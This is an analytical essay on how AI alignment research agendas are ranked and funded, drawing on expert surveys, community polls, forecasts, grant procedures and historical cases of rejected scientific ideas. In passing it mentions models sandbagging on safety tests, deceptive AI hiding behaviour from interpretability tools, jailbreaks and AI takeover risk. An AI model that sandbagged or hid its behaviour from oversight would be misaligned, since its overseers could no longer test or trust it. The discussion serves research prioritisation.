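| Security of model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Six of the nine areas concern security engineering. Protecting a data centre's supply chain from sabotage may be expensive and slow, but engineers broadly know how to start. Eliciting latent knowledge is hard because nobody knows whether a general solution exists. The two have similar tractability scores, although more money would probably help the first more reliably.

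O'Brien and colleagues summarise most of these areas as not tractable with $10 million over two years, which overstates the doubt. A score of 3 on their scale is neutral, and only two of the nine areas scored below it. The eight people who rated the tractability of eliciting latent knowledge leaned slightly towards agreeing that the money would produce significant advances, though they were less sure than other raters were about evaluations.

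The formula gives that difference a lot of weight. If all eight had given eliciting latent knowledge a 5 for importance, its promise would have been 5 × 3.25 = 16.25, which would rank only 19th. The short scale and the definition of severe harm explain some of this. An agenda that would prevent a $20 billion cyberattack and one that would prevent human extinction can both get a 5.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the budget and deadline they chose disadvantage work that needs more time or money. They recommend evaluations, oversight tools and tests of multi-agent systems for funders with less than $10 million and two years, and larger security programmes for those with more. But they asked about only one budget, so the results can't show which of the nine areas would become tractable with $100 million.

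### How much the order can bear

The 53 participants made 546 assessments, or about five for each area. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because each had two or fewer ratings on either question, so their absence does not mean they scored low. The omissions included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI systems can automate AI research.

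Forecasting new abilities ranked first based on three importance ratings, all 5s. If one of the three raters had given it a 4 instead, it would have ranked third, and a 3 would have put it sixth.

Many rankings in the middle of the list are just as uncertain. Suppose four people rate an area and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, which is between the values for the areas that experts agreed on most and least. Each average then has a standard error of 0.5, and a promise score of 18 has a standard error of about 3. A drop from 18 to 15 would move an area from 10th place to 28th. The ranking of the sixth-placed area, finding hidden abilities, is much more reliable because 16 people rated it and largely agreed.

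Different people also rated different areas. Someone who works on multi-agent systems probably rated those and skipped cybersecurity, so part of the gap between two areas' scores may come from one group of specialists rating more generously. Many participants were presumably rating their own field. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check how much this raised the scores.

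O'Brien and colleagues also didn't follow their own rule for the list of the 15 most promising areas. They said that each area had to average at least 4 on both questions, but safety in interactions between AI agents (3.86) and how language models reason (3.50) fell short on tractability. As a result, research on how models reason appears both among the most promising areas and among those that are hard to advance. The list also omits two areas that did qualify, communication protocols between agents and pluralistic value alignment (aligning AI with people whose values differ).

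### Theory near the bottom

The three lowest-ranked areas were all mathematical research on why deep learning works, such as how training algorithms find good solutions. Only three people rated each area, probably the same three, since the areas belong to one category. So few ratings are weak evidence of the field's opinion, although these specialists were at least not promoting their own subject.

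The evidence is better for the low ranking of theory that bears directly on safety, because ten to twelve people rated each of the six areas in that category. These areas, which include formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) and embedded agency (how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself), ranked between 45th and 72nd. Some other theory ranked higher, with theoretical foundations for evaluation at 24th.

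Raters also disagreed sharply, which the average doesn't show. The highest-ranked of the six areas, building AI systems whose design allows people to verify that they are safe, had a mean importance of 3.92 from 12 raters and a variance of 2.63. Only two sets of whole-number ratings fit those figures. In both, at least seven people gave the top score of 5, while at least three gave a 1 or a 2, meaning they thought that solving the problem would do little to reduce severe harm. Experts disagreed more about this area than about any other, but a funder reading only the ranking would see only that it came 45th.

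### The same order a year earlier

An older survey used a different method and produced a similar ranking. In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, recruited about 125 alignment researchers, mostly through a post on the online forum LessWrong. Participants rated how promising they found various research directions, then predicted how other researchers would rate them. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, ranked highest. Next came practical work on today's models, such as fine-tuning, then plans to have AI systems solve alignment, and finally theory.

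The researchers predicted this order accurately, so a funder could have learned it by asking a few well-informed people. A larger survey would have added little. Their accuracy doesn't show that the order is right, since people can also predict an order that only reflects fashion.

Participants generally didn't think that alignment research was on track to succeed, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress, and that the field has settled on approaches that are only the best among similar ones. They have an interest in this conclusion, because their company pursues neglected approaches, most of which would fall under theory. But O'Brien and colleagues included the words "significant, measurable" in their definition of tractability,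 so their survey would have favoured the same kind of work even if raters didn't care about prestige.

The two surveys agree about evaluations and theory, but the comparison is less simple for interpretability. In the 2025 ranking of 76 items, checking and applying interpretability methods came 13th, while tracing a model's features and circuits, the small parts that carry out particular computations, came 60th. Experts disagreed strongly about tracing features and circuits. A single rating for "interpretability" would hide this difference in rank.

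### Whether one list can cover the field

A ranking of existing agendas can't reveal any gaps they leave. Participants in O'Brien and colleagues' study suggested 16 further research directions, but nobody had a chance to rate them. The catalogue's editors acknowledge that they mostly capture work already clear enough to write a paper about, so the catalogue is likely to miss early ideas too.

Counting agendas by the problem they address can expose gaps. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 to corrigibility, which means getting a capable AI system to accept correction and shutdown. A new agenda on corrigibility would have fewer competitors, though the counts don't show which problem deserves more effort.

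Agendas may also have conflicting aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the example of making models more aware of their own situation, which might prevent careless mistakes but might also make models better at sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on safety tests). The paper offers no data on whether this tradeoff occurs. If it does, one expert could rate this work highly because it makes models more reliable, another could rate it poorly because it makes them harder to test, and the average of their ratings would represent neither view.

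*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares techniques by how they could fail instead of by votes. Many popular techniques could fail for the same reasons, so combining them might add less protection than it seems to. Iterated distillation and amplification shares few of these weaknesses, as does Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. Both would require developers to give up considerable speed or performance, which companies in a race may be unwilling to do. The comparison relies on its authors' judgment of what could go wrong, but it accounts for shared weaknesses, which O'Brien and colleagues' formula leaves out. Iterated distillation and amplification came 47th in their ranking, yet it could still deserve a place in a portfolio if it would work when the top-ranked approaches fail.

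### Open platforms and polls

*AI Safety Ideas*, a website that opened for public testing in 2022, lets anyone add and explore research ideas. Its developers wanted a better guide to priorities than the most upvoted post on the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish. When the site opened, they were still planning features that would let users attach hypotheses and results to ideas, offer bounties for results, and track progress across whole agendas. With enough users, these features could have shown whether the most popular ideas worked. One commenter complained that the ideas followed the field's existing assumptions and might put off newcomers with different ones, and a developer agreed. This was hard to avoid because the developers had taken many of the ideas from posts on the field's forums.

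Polls depend even more on who answers. In July 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to rate disputed statements about alignment from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Readers cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements. A panel of 14 researchers had already answered most of the same questions.

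One statement was that, at the margin, work on preventing AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale matters more than work on preventing human extinction and similar catastrophes. Readers leaned against it, with an average of −1.2, while the panel leaned towards it, with an average of +1.2. The panel's view is weak evidence of what alignment researchers in general think, since by one commenter's count about five of the 14 panelists worked mainly on animals or on the possible sentience of AI.

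Interpretability ranked highly in 2024, but 84% of readers agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their inner workings. The panel was almost evenly divided, and some members said it would depend on how developers trained the models. The polls can't settle the question, but they suggest that asking experts which specific obstacle would make an agenda fail is more useful than asking whether an area is promising. A funder could then pay for work on that obstacle first.

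Other recent surveys rank something broader than agendas. In February 2026, 58 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk each chose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that advocacy and policy work led the list, while only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. The question was about extra resources, so respondents may have thought technical research was important but already had a fair share. Commenters also objected that the organisers had drawn heavily on one circle of like-minded people and had given them memos to read. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks, not the research that might reduce them.

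### Forecasting whether others will use the work

FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting tools, used its software to estimate the chance of success of 18 AI safety projects that were seeking money on 31 July 2026. It made separate estimates for a donor giving nothing, part of the request or all of it. A strong project may find money elsewhere, so the difference between the estimates for no donation and a full donation is meant to show how much the donation itself would improve the project's chances.

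A project counted as successful if, by the end of 2028, an outside person or organisation had taken a costly, publicly documented step that relied on the project's new work. FutureSearch chose a specific version of this criterion for each project. The table gives five examples, and its last column divides the gain by the amount requested.

| Project | Full request | Chance with nothing | Chance with full request | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
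|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, a campaign group | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Thane Ruthenis's research on world models | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 13 | 6.5 |
| Abram Demski's theory of trust in AI | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |

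FutureSearch sorted the projects by total gain, which put ControlAI first. Sorting by gain per dollar puts AI Safety Camp first and moves the two small theory projects, by Demski and Ruthenis, to second and third out of 18. A donor with $200,000 could therefore reach a different conclusion from one with $1 million.

Neither order ranks the agendas by value. ControlAI succeeds if 250 parliamentarians in G7 countries other than the United States support its campaign statements, while Demski succeeds if two safety groups adopt the research, so a percentage point isn't worth the same for both. FutureSearch warns readers that the order doesn't imply worthiness.

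Uptake is public and checkable, unlike most scoring forms, but it favours work that influential people already want. Judging by uptake in 2028 would count a theory that needed ten years to prove useful as a failure and reward a poor idea that a government had adopted. The forecasts are also too recent to judge, and FutureSearch has a commercial reason to promote the method.

### How the large funders choose

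Large funders mostly don't use any of these rankings as a formula. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies partly on estimates, projects that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) will give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. That is a little over half of the roughly $1.8 billion projected for all the funders the digest covers, though that total counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications.

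According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training placement with the funder's technical team, Coefficient Giving's staff write up possible projects in terms of importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interview outside experts. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask about it separately. In a call for technical proposals, Coefficient Giving marked its favourite topics and those facing a high bar. It described the list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with".

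Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the funder approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A bold idea can therefore be funded with only two supporters, even if a panel's average score would have ruled it out. But if neither of the two understands an idea, no other reviewer can rescue it, and it may be hard to fund elsewhere because Coefficient Giving supplies much of the field's money.

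In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new organisation called Resolution. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and helped propose debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges the winner. Debate came 32nd in the 2025 survey. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Resolution will work on alignment theory and rigorous experiments, partly automated with AI. Its founders argue that AI systems have only recently become able to make real progress on theory. If they are right, the tractability scores that experts gave theory in early 2025 may already be out of date.

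The grant is 16 times the sum that O'Brien and colleagues asked about, so it doesn't contradict their ranking. Coefficient Giving will pay a base of $108 million, plus up to $52 million depending on hiring and how much computing power Resolution needs. Holding back part of the money lets the funder decide later whether to pay it, but the announced conditions concern Resolution's growth, not whether its early research succeeds.

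The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, has the most explicit procedure. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how 12 recommenders each drew curves estimating how much good additional money for each applicant would do, then revised them after discussion. Tallinn set similar curves for how much to rely on each recommender. Software then simulated how to distribute the money.

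Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to group P does 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million. For group Q, the value starts at 6 units and falls steadily to zero at $2 million. With $1 million to give, the best split is about $540,000 for P and $460,000 for Q, because the next dollar would then do equal good in either group. Funding in rank order would give everything to P. The method accounts for diminishing returns, which a single promise score can't do.

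It also lets a minority of recommenders fund what the others wouldn't. The recommenders worked in three tracks, and the fund added a simulated recommender who averaged everyone's estimates. This simulated recommender accounted for only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million in recommendations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, was recommended for $1.61 million, including $1.56 million from the three recommenders on one track and nothing from the simulated recommender. The simulated recommender had little to spend, so the zero doesn't mean that most recommenders thought the institute worthless, but funding by the average alone would have produced a very different list. Several small theory groups also won grants, including $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory.

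Some governments and companies also fund alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project and new funding that brought total support to £27 million. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the same project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, partly to support conceptual work outside the leading companies. Theory ranks low in the surveys but evidently still gets funding.

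### Nobody has checked the rankings

None of these surveys, polls or funders has shown that the agendas it ranked higher later achieved more. Comparing paper counts wouldn't be enough to show this, because popular areas attract more researchers and money whether or not they deserve them.

O'Brien and colleagues' survey would be a good place to start testing these rankings, because its tractability question is a forecast about spending $10 million over two years. They also asked participants how to measure progress in each area. A funder could choose several areas from the top of the list and several that experts thought important but hard, give each $10 million, and agree on the measures in advance. After two years, judges who didn't know the original scores could assess what each area had achieved.

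Such a trial would test only an area's tractability, not whether solving its problems reduces severe harm, which also depends on whether developers use the solutions. It would be expensive, though its cost would be modest beside the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026 alone. Two years would also be too short to judge an agenda that its supporters expect to take ten.

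## Do the most valuable agendas look infeasible early?

Supporters of agendas that may take ten years often argue that rankings work against the research that matters most. Their argument has four premises:

1. A few agendas hold most of the value.
2. Those agendas tend to look infeasible at first.
3. When a group scores research ideas, it marks down the ones that look infeasible.
4. No cheap test would reveal the valuable ones in time.

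If all four are true, scoring misses the best bets. If valuable agendas usually look feasible from the start, scoring can find them. If a cheap test exists, a funder can run it regardless of the scores.

### Whether a few agendas hold most of the value

A few projects produce much of the value in research, and even among successful projects, a few account for much of it. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, studied Small Grants for Exploratory Research, which the US National Science Foundation ran from 1990 to 2006 for ideas that might not survive peer review. For seven key papers from the programme, they counted how often other researchers cited the articles that cited each paper. Two of the seven papers account for 80% of the total.

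Whole agendas may be less unequal in value than single projects, because an agenda contains many projects and luck evens out across independent ones. For one project with a 5% chance of a payoff of 200, the standard deviation is more than four times the average payoff. For twenty such independent projects together, it is about equal to their average total payoff. But the projects in an agenda usually depend on a shared idea and fail together if the idea is wrong, so this effect may be small. Nobody has measured the value of whole agendas well enough to know.

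In alignment, the value of one agenda may also depend on another. Detecting deception in a model does little good if nobody can correct the model, and correction methods are of little use without a way to tell which models need them. If preventing a disaster takes both, neither agenda holds most of the value, and a funder that backs only one long shot may get nothing even if it succeeds.

### Ideas that reviewers turned down

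In 1994 The Institute for Genomic Research, a private laboratory that Craig Venter had founded in Maryland, asked NIH for money to sequence the genome of the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*. NIH refused, and Claire Fraser, a colleague married to Venter, recalled that the agency "thought it couldn't be done", according to Lewis's *Sequencing Stakes*. NIH refused again after the team had assembled 90% of the genome. The laboratory paid for the work itself and finished in less than a year, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive's *Two Bacterial Genomes Sequenced*. BioCentury's *Venter's short cut* (1995) supports Fraser's account of the refusal, reporting that the government had declined to fund the method.

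The forest biologist Richard Condit proposed studying how trees in tropical forests are related. The National Science Foundation called it a great idea but rejected it because he couldn't prove that the approach would work, according to Pennisi in *New NSF Program Supports Exploratory Research*.

Katalin Karikó spent more than two decades at the University of Pennsylvania trying to treat disease with messenger RNA, which carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. Most scientists thought this was a waste of time because the molecule breaks down easily and causes inflammation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was ‘not of faculty* (2023) reports that the university refused her a tenure-track post because she hadn't won research funding. She and Drew Weissman later modified the molecule so that the immune system would tolerate it, which led to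 COVID-19 vaccines and a Nobel Prize in 2023.

Karikó's critics had different doubts. *Nature* rejected the 2005 paper on the modified molecule for lack of novelty, calling it an "incremental contribution", according to Good Science Project's *Reupping an Article on Katalin Kariko*. By then she and Weissman had shown that the method worked in the laboratory, but the editors evidently didn't see how much it mattered.

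A popular example from AI has the same problem. Word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, received "strong reject" ratings at a machine-learning conference in 2013. CSPaper's *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, a forum post, says the paper won a major conference's Test of Time Award ten years later, but the award went to a follow-up paper by the same team. The reviewers were judging finished results, so they had little reason to ask whether the idea was feasible. Of these four cases, only the bacterial genome and the tropical trees clearly show a funder rejecting a proposal as infeasible.

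### Counting the ideas that stayed infeasible

People mostly retell the stories of rejected ideas that later succeeded. Judging all rejected ideas by the famous ones is survivorship bias, and correcting it requires counting the failures too.

Kyle Siler and colleagues came close to doing this for medical papers by tracing 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading journals, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014). The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. The 14 most-cited articles were all among those rejected, 12 of them without being sent to reviewers.

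These figures don't show that exceptional work is especially likely to be rejected, because the editors had rejected 92% of all the articles that were published. If they had picked their 62 at random, they would still have rejected about 13 of the top 14, with roughly a one-in-three chance of rejecting all 14. The articles they accepted earned more citations on average, so the editors seem to have been able to recognise good articles but not exceptional ones.

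Ordinary rejected papers do worse than the famous ones suggest. According to *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, rejected manuscripts received on average only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

The nearest thing to a base rate for untested ideas comes from medicine. Between 1979 and 1983, six top basic-science journals published 101 articles that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. By 2003, 27 of the promised technologies had been tested in a randomised trial, five had been licensed for use, and one was in wide use, according to *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*. More recently, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* followed 281 treatments for at least ten years after the first animal experiment. Half reached a study in people, 40% reached a randomised trial,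 and 5% won regulatory approval.

Those ideas looked promising to at least some experts. Nobody has shown that ideas experts consider infeasible do better, and it would be surprising if they did.

Even if most breakthroughs looked infeasible at first, a funder would still need to know how many failures did too. Suppose ten ideas in a thousand are breakthroughs and six of those ten look infeasible early on. The table shows how well looking infeasible predicts a breakthrough, depending on how many of the thousand ideas look infeasible.

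| Ideas that look infeasible, out of 1,000 | Breakthroughs among them | Success rate of infeasible-looking ideas | Success rate of the other ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 600 | 6 | 1% | 1% |
| 800 | 6 | 0.75% | 2% |

Most breakthroughs look infeasible in every row, but a funder should prefer infeasible-looking ideas only in the first row. In the last row, it should avoid them unless their successes are worth much more than those of other ideas.

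### A base rate from nearly 5,000 small grants

The most useful count comes from Wagner and Alexander's evaluation of exploratory grants at the National Science Foundation. Programme officers could award these grants without outside review, usually after talking to the applicant. Over 16 years they made 4,972 grants totalling $284 million, an average of less than $60,000 each.

Wagner and Alexander linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results, while a 2007 report from the US National Academies suggested expecting such results from about 3% of high-risk projects. One grant funded researchers who wanted to read DNA by passing it through tiny holes in a membrane, an idea that no refereed paper had yet proposed. Their work helped found a new field of rapid sequencing.

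The 10% figure is weaker than it sounds. The evaluation had no control group, and it found its candidates largely by asking the grant holders and programme directors, then checking citations and documents. The evaluators had expected about 10% of projects to have significant outcomes and 1% to have spectacular ones. The result matches their prediction if "transformative" means significant, and is ten times better if it means spectacular. Many of the projects may also have looked feasible. Only a quarter of the grant holders surveyed said an extremely important reason for applying was that a panel would find the idea too risky, new, controversial or contrary to accepted thinking.

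Even so, the grants were cheap enough that the programme could have tolerated a much lower success rate. At 10%, it spent about $600,000 in first grants for each transformative result. That would have risen to about $1.9 million at 3% and $5.7 million at 1%. These sums leave out the later grants that turned a first result into a new field, but they suggest that a funder doesn't need most infeasible-looking ideas to be good.

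NIH offers less evidence on this question. NIH Common Fund (2021), an evaluation of the agency's awards for high-risk research, warns that its estimates can be imprecise because its samples are small.

### Breakthroughs that looked ordinary

Much valuable research looks routine at the start rather than infeasible. In *Transformative Research Is Not Easily Predicted*, Gravem, Bachhuber and colleagues contacted 110 ecologists who had written very highly cited papers, and 72 replied to their survey. Only four (5.6%) had recognised their work's transformative potential at the proposal stage. Thirty-four realised it only while writing up the work or after finishing it.

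Gravem and colleagues also interviewed six ecologists about how a major discovery had come about. Camille Parmesan studied the range of a single butterfly species, expecting to find local ups and downs. She found that the species was moving north and uphill, which became early evidence that climate change was shifting where animals live. William Ripple went to Yellowstone on university travel money to find out why young aspen trees were failing. A photograph in the visitor centre of a wolf among aspens gave him the idea that the loss of wolves had let elk eat the young trees.

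If these cases are typical, a panel will miss many breakthroughs because nobody, including the applicant, can foresee them. Giving extra points to proposals that look infeasible wouldn't help. A funder would do better to support many competent researchers and let them change direction when they find something unexpected.

The survey also has survivorship bias because it asked only successful people, and it relied on their memories. Ecologists can start with a notebook and a travel grant, but a neutrino telescope has to be planned. An alignment agenda that aims to solve a stated problem is more like the telescope than like ecological fieldwork, so its supporters have to say at the outset what they hope to achieve.

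### Three alignment agendas

Learning from human feedback, now one of the most widely used ideas in alignment, didn't look especially infeasible early on. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used such comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Within a few years the method was standard in training chatbots. Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons, according to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

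The lasting doubt about training models on human feedback is more about its importance than its feasibility. It teaches a model to produce answers people approve of, which may not be enough once people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by tracing the computations inside it, faced more serious doubts about feasibility. Early researchers traced small circuits in image-recognition networks, and it wasn't clear that anyone could do the same in a far larger model. In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of features, internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts, in one of its commercial models. This resolved some of the doubt, but experts in the 2025 survey still ranked tracing features and circuits far below the practical use of interpretability methods.

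Researchers doing this work found that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its internal activity, and this finding now has a practical use. Chen and colleagues used AI agents to make models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The agents' methods combined ordinary safety training with edits to that direction. The agenda has produced useful results, but its original aim, a full account of how a large model works, is still a long way off.

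Eliciting latent knowledge looked hard from the start and still does. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in 2021, and early the next year the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas. It rewarded a few dozen partial proposals, but none solved the problem. Chen and colleagues listed it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, and limited their own work to problems that public benchmarks can measure.

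We can't estimate a success rate from three famous agendas, because that sample leaves out the ones that people abandoned and forgot. Five years without a solution also doesn't show that an agenda is hopeless. Karikó joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989, 16 years before the paper that made her method practical. But the three histories count against the claim that valuable agendas generally looked infeasible, because the one that developers adopted most widely was easy to demonstrate early.

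### Whether group scoring is to blame

Experiments on reviewers give some support to the claim that groups mark down ideas that look infeasible. This is a problem only if reviewers mark them down too far, since a low chance of success is a good reason for a low score. Short scoring scales and counting the same doubt twice can both cause excessive markdowns, but how often this happens depends on the scoring form and formula, which a funder can change.

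Letting individuals decide instead of groups doesn't necessarily make funding decisions bolder. The National Science Foundation let its programme officers spend up to 5% of the budget on exploratory grants, but a review in 2001 found that they were using only about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the agency didn't reward staff for taking risks. If so, a funder that replaces its panels with individual officers will also have to protect those officers when their projects fail.

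Ideas that lose in group scoring sometimes get funding another way. Karikó worked for years in the laboratories of colleagues who could spare some money, and Venter's institute had its own money. In alignment, an agenda with a poor average score can still get funding from Coefficient Giving if two people there support it.

These escape routes create a second form of survivorship bias, which hides evidence for the argument. We can see the infeasible-looking ideas that someone rescued, but not the good ones that died for lack of money. In Siler's study, 189 of the 946 rejected manuscripts never appeared in another journal, even though authors can try hundreds of journals. Someone with an unusual alignment agenda may have only two or three possible funders. Nobody knows how many good agendas have been lost this way, and we can't find out by studying successful ones.

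### Whether a cheap test exists

Small first grants have a good record as tests. About two-thirds of the exploratory grant holders in Wagner and Alexander's survey had used their results in an ordinary grant proposal, or planned to. Among those who had applied, 73% had won the grant, 18% had been turned down and 9% were waiting. By comparison, the foundation funded fewer than about one in four ordinary proposals in 2005. People whose first experiments failed presumably didn't apply, which explains part of the difference, but first grants are meant to screen out those projects.

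AI has made some tests far cheaper. Chen and colleagues built AI agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem at once for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score on public benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results before trying again. They also had to preserve the model's general abilities. The winning methods held up on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

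Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and up to eight hours to develop a method. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost roughly $130 in model fees over that time, not counting graphics processors. The study paid human researchers $150 an hour.

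The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues point out. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, so its success was partly due to luck. For a funder, the effort required matters more than who won, because trying 150 versions of an approach used to take a research group many months.

But the agents could work this way only because they had benchmarks to measure whether a method had helped. Eliciting latent knowledge has no such benchmark, because people can't check the answers. Cheap trials will therefore help most with agendas that experts already consider tractable, and the other agendas may look even less feasible by comparison.

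The agents also tended to repeat published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a family of methods that grew out of learning from human feedback. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI model judged novel, the winning methods became more novel than the human ideas. In open-ended audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A funder that wants agents to try unusual ideas will have to tell them to and accept some worse results.

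### Cheaper proofs and a longer queue

Computers can also check mathematical proofs, so agendas that aim to prove AI systems safe might benefit in the same way. These agendas ranked low in the 2025 survey, but AI systems can now write some computer-checked proofs, which should reduce the work people have to do.

If such proofs become much easier to write, people who rated proof-based agendas as infeasible because the proofs would take too long should raise their scores. People who doubted that anyone could state what to prove would have less reason to. Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers, fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Researchers have no comparable statement of what it would mean for a large language model to be honest. AI may help to write one, but a proof checker can't confirm that a definition captures what people care about.

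In science more widely, AI may also produce ideas faster than researchers can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

A longer queue of ideas would leave a funder with more candidates for each test it can afford, so choosing well would matter more, even though each test would cost no more. Some alignment tests may also stay slow. Training a small model takes half an hour, but Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably.

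### When time is short

An agenda's supporters may be right about its value, but the work may still take too long. If AI systems that could cause a catastrophe arrive within a few years, an agenda that needs ten years of human work may finish too late to affect them. In that case, low feasibility within two years is a sound reason not to prioritize the agenda.

The strength of the objection depends on the chance that there will be enough time. Suppose a quick agenda has a 25% chance of a payoff of 10, so it is worth 2.5 however soon advanced AI arrives. A slow agenda has a 10% chance of a payoff of 100, so it is worth 10, but only if its researchers get ten years. If the chance of getting ten years is 20%, the slow agenda is worth 2 and the quick one is the better bet. Above 25%, the slow one is better. Two experts who agree about the science could therefore rank the agendas differently if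 they disagree about when advanced AI will arrive.

The answer may also differ between researchers and funders. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable in the earliest scenario, and projects that pay off slowly in the later ones. Forethought judges that experienced people who can start work now probably have the most influence on the risk of AI takeover if AI arrives soon. Money probably achieves more over a somewhat longer period, because organisations need time to hire and train people. These are rough estimates, but they give a foundation reason to look further ahead than the two years in the expert survey.

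In the LessWrong post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) challenges the objection, arguing that researchers can direct AI systems to complete an unfinished agenda. Partial progress on a theory that would otherwise take decades could then be useful within a few years, because it gives people something more definite to ask for than "solve alignment".

In a comment on the post, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that an AI company's leaders would have to choose to spend their AI workforce on the agenda. John Wentworth replied that outside researchers could do the work themselves as long as one leading company kept selling access to its models, although other commenters doubted that companies would continue to sell it. Charbel-Raphaël thought that a short deadline still cuts the usefulness of long-term research by perhaps a factor of ten, and that handing over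 a mistaken theory could entrench it.

Even a tenfold loss can leave the slow agenda ahead. In the earlier example, suppose that it keeps a tenth of its value when time runs out, because AI systems may complete it. Its total value becomes

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

which is slightly more than the quick agenda's 2.5. Without the handover it was worth 2. The result is sensitive to a guess about how much AI systems would gain from unfinished human work.

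Chen and colleagues' experiment offers a little evidence on how much agents gain from human groundwork. They ran agents 30 times starting from a human researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and the two sets performed about equally well. But agents in both sets could read a survey of earlier research. In a single run on sycophancy without that survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 29% with it. The agents may have gained more from the accumulated literature than from one person's suggestion. All the problems had benchmarks, so the results can't show how much agents would gain from human groundwork on a problem that nobody can score.

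One commenter on Vladimir_Nesov's post suggested that, if AI assistance is coming soon, the most important thing to produce is a way to verify an approach, so that people can safely hand it over to AI. A funder could then ask what the researchers would leave behind if they had to stop in two years, which is a more specific question than whether the whole agenda is feasible by then. Eliciting latent knowledge already has a clear problem statement, and a reliable test of proposed solutions would be worth funding even if its inventors never found a solution.
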